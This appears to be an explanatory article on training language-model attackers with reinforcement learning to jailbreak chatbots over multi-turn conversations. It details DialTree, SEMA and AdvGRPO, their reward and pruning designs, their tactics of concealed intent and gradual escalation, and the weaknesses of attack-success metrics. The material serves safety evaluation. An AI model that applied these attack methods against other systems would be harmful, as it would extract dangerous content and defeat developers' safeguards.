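# Limitations and future directions of automated multi-turn red-teaming with reinforcement learning

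## How a language model is trained to attack another over several turns

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before malicious users do. With language models, it usually means trying to get the model to produce text that its developer has trained it to withhold, such as instructions for a crime or someone's private data. The results help the developer estimate how often such attacks succeed, and they provide examples for further safety training.

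At first, people wrote most attacks by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks that people had written against Anthropic's language models. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds of model in the study showed no such trend.

Human red-teaming is expensive. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) commissioned experienced red-teamers to attack four defended models. Each attempt could take 30 minutes, as many as three people tried each request, and up to two more reviewed the outcome. A separate test on 43 biosecurity questions took 240 hours of labour. The cost also limits the variety of attacks, since a small team will not think of everything. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse,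 but still had to withdraw it in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the Tay case to argue for automation, on the grounds that a second language model can write hundreds of thousands of test questions, including some that no tester would have thought to ask.

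Li and colleagues' results are also often used to argue for testing whole conversations. Their human red-teamers passed 70% success on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, against defences with reported success rates below 10% for automated single-message attacks. Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn (a message from the attacker and the reply to it). The comparison changes both the attacker, from program to human, and the format, from single message to conversation, and Li and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of turns by comparing single-message attacks with conversations built around the same harmful requests. The conversations expose more failures, even when each message looks harmless on its own. One reason, according to *MT-JailBench* (2026), is that multi-turn attacks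 exploit a chatbot's ability to accumulate context and infer what the user wants. Developers can hardly remove this ability, because it is what makes the chatbot useful.

### From single messages to whole conversations

Perez and colleagues introduced the basic arrangement. An attacker (a language model) writes a question, the target (the model under test) answers, and a judge (here a smaller classifier) decides whether the answer is offensive. When the attacker was only prompted, 3.7% of its half a million questions drew offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which gives a model a numerical reward for each output and shifts it toward outputs that score well. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one kind of question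 that worked and kept asking it.

They had expected something like this and had added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A weaker penalty gave more successes and less variety. They also used prompting to generate whole dialogues of up to eight turns, in which the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. They used reinforcement learning only for single questions.

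In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between attack success and diversity. In their tests at OpenAI, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time with a diversity score of 0.02, while prompting with one example succeeded 1% of the time with a diversity score of 0.24. To address this trade-off, they had a language model write thousands of separate goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, and gave the attacker extra reward when an attempt differed in style from its earlier attempts at the same goal. The full method succeeded 79% of the time with a diversity score of 0.14.

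"Multi-step" in that title refers to successive separate attempts rather than turns in one conversation. The target receives each attempt as a new request that doesn't include the earlier ones. The reward combined a general content filter with the question specific to the goal, and the attackers mostly learned to trigger the filter without pursuing the goal. By the goal-specific measure, the multi-step attackers succeeded 3% of the time.

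Keeping attacks varied remains a problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made attackers more effective, but that their successful attacks were on average slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model they started from.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, believed they were the first to apply reinforcement learning to the sequence of turns in a conversation. A second group followed within months with DialTree, described in detail below. Much larger efforts have since used the approach. For example, *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through self-play against models that are themselves trained to resist it.

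### The conversation as a decision problem

Belaire and colleagues describe red-teaming as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making decisions over time. At each step, an agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward.

In a multi-turn attack the pieces are these:

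- **State:** the goal, meaning the forbidden output that the attacker must obtain, together with the dialogue so far.
- **Action:** the attacker's next message.
- **Transition:** the target's reply, which joins the dialogue. The target picks its words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different states.
- **Reward:** a score from the judge whose ratings the attacker trains to raise, known as the reward model.

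The attacker receives the whole state, including the goal, while the target receives only the attacker's messages and its own past replies.

Training an attacker model is harder than training a model to solve mathematics problems for three reasons. The reward may come only at the end of a long conversation, so it is unclear which message led to it. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn. Finally, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but only another fallible model or a paid human reviewer can judge whether a reply is harmful.

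Belaire and colleagues dealt with the late reward by splitting the attacker into one part that chooses an approach for each turn and another that writes the message. The planning part's reward for each turn is the harm score of the target's reply minus the harm score of the attacker's message, which favours attackers whose messages look innocent. Another learned model estimates how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring, so a turn can count as good even when the target has not yet produced anything harmful.

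Another way to shrink the problem is to ignore the target's replies. A closed-loop attacker reads each reply before it writes its next message, while an open-loop attacker writes all its messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the target replies. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an open-loop attacker so that the search covers only sequences of messages, instead of every combination of messages and replies, and so that the trainer can produce attacks in large batches. The open loop is also meant to avoid what the paper calls intent drift, in which a mild deflection by the target early on can lead a closed-loop attacker toward a harmless related subject in later turns.

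Their reward guards against drift as well. During training, the trainer still plays each script out against a live target, and a judge rates the final reply from 0 to 1 on three scales:

reward = ½ × alignment with the goal × (risk + detail)

The reward is the combined score for risk and detail multiplied by alignment, which measures how fully the reply answers the original goal, so a dangerous answer to a different question gets a low reward. For example, a reply that scores 0.9 for both risk and detail gets a reward of 0.9 if its alignment is 1, but only 0.18 if its alignment is 0.2.

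Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) returned to the closed loop in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their judge scores the reply at every turn, each turn becomes a separate training example, and the conversation stops once a reply scores above 0.9. They argue that this gives a more realistic training signal and teaches the attacker to adapt. In principle, a closed-loop attacker can do anything an open-loop attacker can, because it can ignore the replies. The open loop is therefore preferable only if it uses fewer resources or makes training more reliable. A target that withstands a fixed script may still fail against an attacker that can change its approach after a refusal.

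### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Feng, Bullwinkel and the DialTree team all train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO.

Any method of this family has to decide whether an output was better or worse than expected. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to predict the expected reward, and that model is typically about as large as the one in training, which is a heavy burden on memory. GRPO drops it. The trainer samples a group of outputs for the same task and uses their average reward as the expectation. In red-teaming each output is a rollout, one conversation generated during training, and the rollouts in a group share a goal. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a rollout with reward *R* gets this advantage:

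$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose that the attacker holds four conversations about one goal and the judge passes only the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful conversation gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other outcomes give other weights:

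| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

The trainer then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the attacker wrote in a conversation with a positive advantage, and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Training limits these changes in two ways. It removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in a single update (20% in DialTree), and it penalises differences between the attacker and a reference copy of it.

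In the top and bottom rows of the table, where all four conversations fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula is undefined. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in these cases, and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This matters for red-teaming because, with a reward of only 0 or 1, the attacker gets no training signal from a target that always resists or always gives way.

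Rare successes carry great weight. If a share *p* of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). One success among 32 rollouts gets about +5.6, against −0.18 for each of the 31 failures. A developer wants this when the success is real, but if the judge has mistaken a failure for a success, that mistake gets the largest advantage in the group.

### DialTree step by step

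Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) combined GRPO with a branching search over conversations in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, published at ICLR 2026. The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, and trains against the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose weights stay frozen.

An off-the-shelf model often refuses to write attacks because it has had safety training too. Guo and colleagues therefore began with supervised training, in which the attacker learned to imitate 397 example conversations where another model, Zephyr-7B-beta, played both sides. Each attacker message in the examples comes with private reasoning about how to proceed. This stage makes the attacker refuse less often and teaches it to write, in order, a marker, its reasoning, a second marker and the message to send.

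**Branching.** Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker on 500 goals from three public collections. For each goal, the attacker writes four different opening messages, and the target answers each one. The attacker then writes four different replies to each answer, and the process repeats for at most five turns. A branch ends early if the judge records a success. The result is a dialogue tree, a set of rollouts that share their opening turns and split where the attacker's messages differ. If every branch continued, the tree would have 4 branches after one turn, 16 after two and 1,024 after five.

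**Pruning.** Three rules keep the tree manageable.

1. *Format.* A branch goes if the attacker's output lacks either the reasoning or the message.
2. *Topic.* A classifier compares the message with the goal and estimates the probability that the message follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. The branch goes if the probabilities of "follows" and "neither" add up to less than 0.9.
3. *Width.* If more than 32 branches survive a turn, a random draw keeps 32.

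The topic rule looks lenient, since classifiers of this type normally label an unrelated sentence "neither", which counts as a pass, but it still helped in Guo and colleagues' comparisons. Their description of when pruning happens is not quite consistent. In the main text, the target replies and the judge checks for success before the pruning rules apply, while in the algorithm listing, badly formed and off-topic messages are removed before they reach the target. The second order saves calls to the target. It also prevents an off-topic message from counting as a success, which can happen under the first order if the judge flags the reply.

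**Reward.** During training, the judge is HarmAug-Guard, a small classifier built to detect harmful content. It takes the goal, the attacker's message and the target's reply, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if any turn in the conversation scores above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

An "any turn" rule gives the judge several chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent from turn to turn, a conversation of five harmless turns would earn the reward 23% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent. Guo and colleagues also cap replies at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so the judge often receives only the opening of an answer.

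For each update, GRPO uses a group of at most 32 conversations per goal. If pruning leaves fewer, training continues with those and no replacements are drawn. Every token in a conversation gets the same advantage. This seems a crude way to reward five separate messages, because a weak opening message in a successful conversation gets as much credit as the message that made the attack succeed.

The tree reduces this problem. Suppose two opening messages, A and B, each have two continuations, and only one of the four conversations succeeds, a continuation of A. As in the example above, the successful conversation gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The text of opening A appears in two rollouts, so its net weight in the update is +1.15 (ignoring differences in length), while that of opening B is −1.15. The successful continuation of A gets +1.73 and the failed one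 −0.58. Training can therefore compare the two openings, as well as continuations of the same opening, although the judge scored only whole conversations. Four unrelated conversations would allow no such comparison at the later turns.

After the supervised stage, almost all of the attacker's outputs had the right format. In the first attempts at reinforcement learning, the share of invalid outputs, which lacked the reasoning or the message, unexpectedly rose from near zero to over 70%. Each invalid output removed a branch from the tree, so the attacker had less and less to learn from.

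Guo and colleagues base their explanation on how GRPO updates the model. Early in training, about 60% of conversations had negative advantages. The update lowers the probability of every token in those conversations, including the layout markers that the attacker had placed correctly. Over many failed attacks, this also makes the attacker less likely to use the correct format.

The fix is to mask the markers, leaving them out of the update, whenever a conversation's advantage is negative. They stay in when the advantage is positive or zero, so success continues to reinforce the layout. With this selective mask, the share of conversations containing a malformed turn stayed below half for most of the training, and the reward rose steadily. Without any masking, nearly all conversations contained a malformed turn within 40 training steps, and the reward fell almost to zero. Masking the markers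 in every conversation only delayed the decline to about step 60. The explanation remains a hypothesis, but this last result fits it reasonably well, because shielding the markers from negative updates was not enough without the reinforcement that successes provide.

The tree is used only during training. The trained attacker holds a single conversation of up to five turns for each goal, adapting its messages to the target's replies. Guo and colleagues reported that it succeeded 81.5% of the time on average against twelve other models from 2024 and 2025, as scored by a different judge from the one used in training.

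### Where the open problems enter the loop

Later systems keep the same general shape. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) divides it into four roles (goal generator, attacker, target system and scorer) and separates the target and the scorer from the training code, so that a developer can replace either without rewriting the rest. Four problems remain open, each at its own point in the loop:

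- **The target.** Researchers often train against a small, weak model because it is cheap and gives way often enough to produce a signal, and the attacker may then learn weaknesses that stronger models do not share.
- **The judge.** The reward comes from an automatic judge that makes mistakes, and training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the target has produced anything harmful.
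- **The rollouts.** Every extra branch and every extra turn means more text to generate and more replies to score, so the trainer can explore only a tiny part of the possible conversations.
- **The return to the start.** After a developer has used the attacks to improve a model's safety training, the loop should run again with the improved model as the target, and few studies take that step.

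## What an attack success rate can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence on these four problems consists of attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR is usually the percentage of goals the attacker achieves, rather than the percentage of attacks that succeed. A tester takes a list of forbidden outputs (the goals), lets the attacker try for each one, and counts those for which the judge records a success. The ASR depends on the attacker, the target, the goals, the judge and the budget (the number of attempts per goal and turns per attempt).

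*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens an attack success rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors study the patients in a trial mainly to learn about future patients. Similarly, a tester uses a few hundred goals and an imperfect judge to estimate how often attacks of a certain kind really succeed across a class of goals.

### A lower bound on the best attack

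Suppose that the judge is always right. If one attacker achieves 71% of the goals, the best attacker with the same budget must achieve at least 71%, since it could simply copy the first one. Leaving sampling error aside, and writing $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all attackers with that budget,

$$\text{ASR}(A) \le \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(A')$$

Although a high attack success rate proves that the target is weak, a low rate may only mean that the attacker was poor, because the inequality puts no limit on the gap between its two sides.

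The gap can be very large. Guo and colleagues ran nine attack methods against Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on the same 200 HarmBench goals. The eight older methods achieved between 0% and 26% of the goals. The ninth, DialTree, achieved 1.5% after its supervised stage and 71% after reinforcement learning. A tester who stopped after the supervised stage would have had a reassuringly low rate and no sign that it was misleading.

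Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give two reasons why a search can miss a failure: it may explore the wrong kind of input, or it may settle on an attack that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They also point out that a search can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice. A high ASR therefore shows what a determined attacker can do, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary users receive harmful replies.

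The lower bound also depends on having a sound judge and goals that are actually forbidden. A judge that counts harmless replies as successes can push the measured rate above what any attacker achieves. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from a large comparison of attack methods. The target models had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests before any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found one where complying would clearly break the developer's policy, two where it clearly would not, and seven that were borderline.

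### Guarantees that cover every attacker

To show that a target is safe, a developer would need a bound that holds for all attackers. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define what such a guarantee would look like for a conversation of *k* turns:

$$\rho_k = \inf_{\nu \in \Pi} \Pr(\text{the conversation is safe after every one of } k \text{ turns})$$

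Here Π is a set of permitted attackers, and the infimum is the lowest probability any of them can cause. A proven value for ρ<sub>k</sub> covers every attacker in Π, while an ASR describes just one.

The simplest way to prove a lower bound on the safety of a whole conversation is to multiply the worst-case probabilities that each turn stays safe. If each turn stays safe with probability at least 0.95 whatever the attacker does, the lower bound is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, for ten turns and about 0.08 for fifty. It stays above 0.9 for only two turns.

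Better bounds require assumptions about the target. Liu and colleagues use one called "safety persistence", which says that whatever the attacker sends, with probability at least β the next turn is safe and the conversation keeps a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The probability that all of the first *k* turns are safe is then at least β<sup>k</sup>, which is 0.82 for ten turns if β is 0.98. They also prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. If each turn is independently safe with probability *p*, regardless of the message, the probability that all *k* turns are safe is exactly *p*<sup>k</sup>, so no proof can give a better bound for that system.

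The guarantee is limited by the set Π, which in Liu and colleagues' experiments contains attackers who change a reference message by up to five characters. DialTree writes entirely new messages, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Liu and colleagues also estimated β by sampling, but β is defined over every safe state and every permitted attacker, and no sample can check them all. They give conditions from which β could be derived mathematically, but in many practical settings these yield β = 0, which provides no guarantee.

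For open-ended conversation, Π would have to include every possible message. A single message of 256 tokens, from a vocabulary of 128,000, can take more than 10<sup>1,300</sup> forms. That is too many to test, and nobody has a usable mathematical account of how a change in meaning affects a model's reply. A proof would also need an exact definition of a harmful reply, but testers have to rely on judges instead.

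Some systems offer weaker certificates. *Lumos* (2025) draws conversations at random from a specified graph of related questions and calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate. *BEAVER* (2025) computes firm bounds for one fixed prompt, but its guarantees for a distribution of prompts are also statistical. With 300 prompts per task, it certified at 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. These certificates hold for conversations or prompts drawn from the stated source, but an attacker looking for the worst case can use others.

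### Several attempts at the same goal

ASR@*k* is the share of goals achieved in at least one of *k* attempts. If a single attempt achieves goal *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, and attempts at the same goal are independent, its expected value over *n* goals is

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Guo and colleagues reported that DialTree achieved 71% of goals on Claude 4 Sonnet in one attempt and 96.5% in five. If every goal had the same 71% chance of success on each attempt, all five attempts would fail with probability 0.29<sup>5</sup> = 0.002, and ASR@5 would be 99.8%. Out of 200 goals, an average of 0.4 would remain unachieved, but seven did. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because even if the true rate for one attempt were as low as 65%, seven or more goals would remain unachieved in only about one in 10,000 such tests.

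The better explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. Extra attempts are wasted on goals that have already fallen and achieve little on the hardest ones, so the calculation for equally hard goals gives a ceiling. The same pattern appears with the other attackers that Guo and colleagues tried on this target:

| Attacker | One attempt | Five attempts | Five attempts if all goals were equally hard |
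|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree | 71% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| X-Teaming (several prompted models working together) | 9.5% | 32.5% | 39.3% |
| DialTree before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 4% | 7.3% |

DialTree's success rates of 71% and 96.5% are consistent with two different possibilities for how hard the hardest goals are. In the first, this attacker can never achieve 3.4% of the goals and succeeds in 73.5% of attempts at each of the others. In the second, every goal is achievable, and the chances of success vary smoothly between 0 and 1 (for example, following a Beta distribution with parameters 2.13 and 0.87). After 20 attempts per goal, 3.4% of the goals would remain unachieved in the first case but only 0.3% in the second. Fifteen more attempts at each of the seven goals not yet achieved, 105 conversations in all, would probably distinguish between the two.

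The group behind SEMA has turned this kind of reasoning into a forecasting method. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success chances across goals follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β (unrelated to the β above). For a large number of attempts *N*, this gives

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}$$

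where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of surviving goals shrinks as *N*<sup>−α</sup>, and α is small when many goals have a chance close to zero.

They tested the formula with three attackers, two targets and two judges on 159 HarmBench goals. From 100 attempts per goal, their preferred estimate predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each goal's observed success rate directly gave an error of 12.04 points. This method treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, but a goal with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt will usually have none in 100 attempts and probably at least one in 1,000.

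The ranking of attackers can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitals did worse than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random alterations had achieved 92.6% of the goals and ADV-LLM 75.2%, according to one of the judges. All three attackers sent single messages, so it is still unclear whether the Beta assumption holds for conversations. Repeating the 100-attempt measurement with a five-turn attacker would take up to 79,500 replies from the target for each attacker-target pair.

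### Sampling error and repeated training

A rate measured on 200 goals also carries sampling error. For a rate of 71%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{200}} = 0.032$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far, about 6 points, on either side. The interval runs from roughly 65% to 77%. Halving it would take 800 goals. The calculation treats the goals as a random draw from some larger population. HarmBench is a curated list, so the interval is at best a rough guide to how the attacker would do on other goals.

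A result of zero also has a margin of error. GCG, one of the eight older methods, searches for strings of text that make a model comply. It achieved none of the 200 goals on Claude 4 Sonnet. If its true success rate were 1.5%, a test of this size would still show no successes about 5% of the time, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5%. That limit applies only to GCG, and DialTree reached 71% on the same target and goals.

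Two hundred goals are also too few to reveal failures that appear once in 100,000 requests, which matter when a model receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures from small samples. For each test request, they measured the probability *p* that the model would produce a given harmful output, which can be above zero even if every sampled reply is a refusal. They converted *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten highest scores in the sample. These scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests it takes to find a score that high. They extended the line to forecast the score of the worst request in a much larger set.

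When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In wider tests of the worst request, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. The forecasting method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. A developer cannot count on either condition against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, because the training is meant to change which requests the attacker sends.

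The training process itself adds variation. Guo and colleagues trained their attacker five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the success rate was 3.0 points on GPT-4.1-mini, 3.4 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.1 on GPT-4o, 8.0 on o3-mini and 10.8 on Grok-4. They did not report it for Claude 4 Sonnet. With 200 goals and a success rate near 90%, luck in individual conversations would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points, so it explains little of the Grok-4 figure. Most of the rest presumably reflects real differences between the trained attackers, though five runs are too few to measure the spread precisely. For Grok-4, the success rate in the paper's main results is 75%, while the mean of the five runs is 90.4%.

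A tester who trains only one attacker may get a weak one. For a lower bound, the tester can train several and use the best, since a real adversary could do the same. But if the tester picks the winner and reports its score on the same goals, that score will on average overstate how well the winner does on new goals, because the winner probably owes part of its score to luck. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a maximum chosen this way from the winner's performance on new goals, which has to be measured on a fresh set.

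### Why published rates do not form a ranking

The average success rates reported for DialTree and SEMA are only 1.4 points apart, but they come from very different tests:

| | DialTree | SEMA |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Targets | 12 | 3 |
| Goals | 200 from HarmBench | 520 from AdvBench |
| Reply that counts | any turn | last turn only |
| Judges in the study | GPT-4o, top score on a five-point scale | two classifiers and a check for refusal phrases |

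Counting success at any turn, rather than only at the last, could by itself change the success rate a great deal. Guo and colleagues found that the share of conversations with a top-scoring harmful reply rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth and then levelled off. If those figures cover the same conversations as DialTree's 81.5% success rate, counting only the last turn would have lowered that rate by about 20 points. Feng and colleagues had good reason to count only the last turn for SEMA, because its scripts build up to a final message meant to draw out the answer.

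*MultiBreak* defines the rate differently, as the share of attack scripts that succeed. It contains 10,389 scripts for 2,665 goals, so each goal counts once for each of its scripts. The selection also favoured scripts that had already worked on a panel of models, so a high success rate on this collection is partly a result of how it was compiled.

Differences in the number of attempts can be even more misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for GCG on the same target. The new method had 392 attempts per goal, spread across 49 sampling settings, while GCG had only one. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> = 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting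 that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge and roughly the same number of attempts. A new attack should at least outperform repeating the unmodified request, but many papers do not report that comparison.

Using the same judge for every target does not make attack success rates (ASRs) fully comparable, because the judge can make different mistakes on different targets. In one worked example, two targets have the same true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It more often mislabels harmless replies as harmful for one target and more often misses harmful replies from the other, so the expected measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

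Comparisons within one study are safer because the researchers can hold the goals, the judge and the number of attempts fixed. Guo and colleagues did this for DialTree and the eight methods they compared it with, though the methods still differed in how many messages they sent. To compare results across studies, researchers would need to store every reply from every attempt. Others could then apply a common judge and threshold, count success at any turn or only at the last, and recompute the rate for a number of attempts that both studies had made. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the released code often leaves out the calculation. They had to rerun the experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

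## Experiments on transfer from weak and strong targets

An attacker earns reward only by getting past the defences of its training target, so training on a small, cheap model may not prepare it for a stronger one. If its attacks on the stronger model fail, the developer could take this as evidence that the model is safe, when the attacker was not trained well enough to test it.

The experiments in this section measure transfer, which is success against targets the attacker was not trained against. A strong target can be capable, meaning that it does well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, or resistant, meaning that attacks on it seldom succeed. The two often go together, but GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, resisted DialTree much better than Llama-3.3-70B did.

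### One small training target, twelve test targets

DialTree is the most striking case of transfer from a weak target, because its 8B attacker trained only against Llama-3.2-1B. Guo and colleagues tested it on their twelve other models both before and after reinforcement learning, with 200 HarmBench goals that had not appeared in training:

| Target | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain in points |
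|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.5% | 89.5% | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 85% | 27 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53.5% | 90% | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 81.5% | 30.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 83% | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.5% | 87.5% | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 86% | 41.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43% | 88.5% | 45.5 |
| o3-mini | 22% | 86.5% | 64.5 |
| Grok-4 | 7.5% | 75% | 67.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3% | 53.5% | 50.5 |
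| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.5% | 71% | 69.5 |

After training against a 1B model, the attacker's average success rate across the twelve targets rose from 37% to 81.5%. The gains were largest on the four targets where its success rate had been lowest. The two Llama targets showed some of the smallest gains, which suggests that the attacker did not mainly learn the quirks of Llama models. Its average success rate after training was 85.5% on the Llama targets and 80.6% on the other ten, at most a modest advantage.

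The attacker may have learned conversational tactics that work on most chatbots. Guo and colleagues found tactics in its conversations that the 397 training examples did not contain, such as disguising the purpose of a request and becoming more specific over several turns. Attacks that rely on the peculiarities of one model transfer less well. Feng and colleagues tested ADV-LLM, a model trained against Llama-3-8B to append strings of text to harmful requests. On HarmBench, it achieved 69.2% of goals on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and 29.6% on GPT-4.1-mini. On AdvBench, another standard list of harmful requests, the figures were 63.7% and 6.7%. Both attackers practised on small Llama models, so the size of the training target alone cannot explain why one transferred and the other mostly did not.

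Guo and colleagues' results show that a 1B training target can be enough to produce a strong attacker. Because the study used only one training target, the results do not establish whether a different one would have produced a better attacker. This gap matters most for GPT-oss-20B, where DialTree failed on 93 of the 200 goals. Those failures may reflect real resistance or defences that the attacker never encountered in training.

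### Training against GPT-4.1

For their method, AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft instead trained attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters against GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. They write that a relatively strong training target gave more effective attacks and better transfer, but they report no comparison of training targets in the main text or appendices to support this.

A 14B attacker trained against GPT-4.1 achieved 91% of HarmBench goals on that model. On three models it had not been trained against (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), it achieved 82% to 93%, depending on the model and the list of goals. All three are small, so this is transfer from a more capable target to less capable ones. DialTree tested transfer in the opposite direction, which is the one that matters to a developer who trains an attacker cheaply against a weak target and wants to test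 a flagship model.

Before any training, AdvGRPO's 14B attacker achieved about 60% of the goals in multi-turn attacks on GPT-4.1, the target it was trained against. By that measure, GPT-4.1 was fairly easy to attack despite its capability, so AdvGRPO's results are weak evidence of how well training would work against a target that resists almost every attack.

The study does contain a useful indirect comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran SEMA, the open-loop attacker, using a version built on the same 14B model as their own attacker. In Feng and colleagues' reported results, this version had trained against Llama-3.1-8B. The judge and the test goals were the same for both attackers:

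| Target | AdvGRPO, HarmBench | SEMA, HarmBench | AdvGRPO, AdvBench | SEMA, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | 84.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 82.0% | 71.5% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% | 79.5% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 75.5% | 88.3% | 96.6% |

On AdvBench, SEMA did slightly better than AdvGRPO against GPT-4.1, although AdvGRPO had trained against that model. This result probably overstates SEMA's performance, because SEMA trained on a random 80% of AdvBench, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on a split of the same list. If the two splits were independent, SEMA had already trained on about 80% of the test goals.

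HarmBench is the fairer test because neither attacker trained on it. AdvGRPO's lead on HarmBench is 6.5 points against GPT-4.1 and 9 to 10.5 points against the other three targets. Since the lead is smallest against GPT-4.1, which AdvGRPO trained against, there is no sign that the attacker learned something specific to that target. With 200 goals per target, though, the differences between these leads could easily be due to chance.

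AdvGRPO's overall lead over SEMA also cannot be attributed to its stronger training target, because the methods differ in other ways. AdvGRPO can adapt to each reply, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest is why it does better on unfamiliar goals. It also receives a separate reward for the quality of its messages, and its reward model is GPT-4.1, while SEMA uses the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

AdvGRPO and DialTree share two test targets, and their attackers are close in size (7B and 8B). AdvGRPO did better on Llama-3.1-8B (88.5% against 81.5%), while DialTree did better on Gemma-2-9B (83% against 78.5%). This comparison also means little, because the two studies used different base models, rewards, training goals and judges.

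### Two studies that varied the training target

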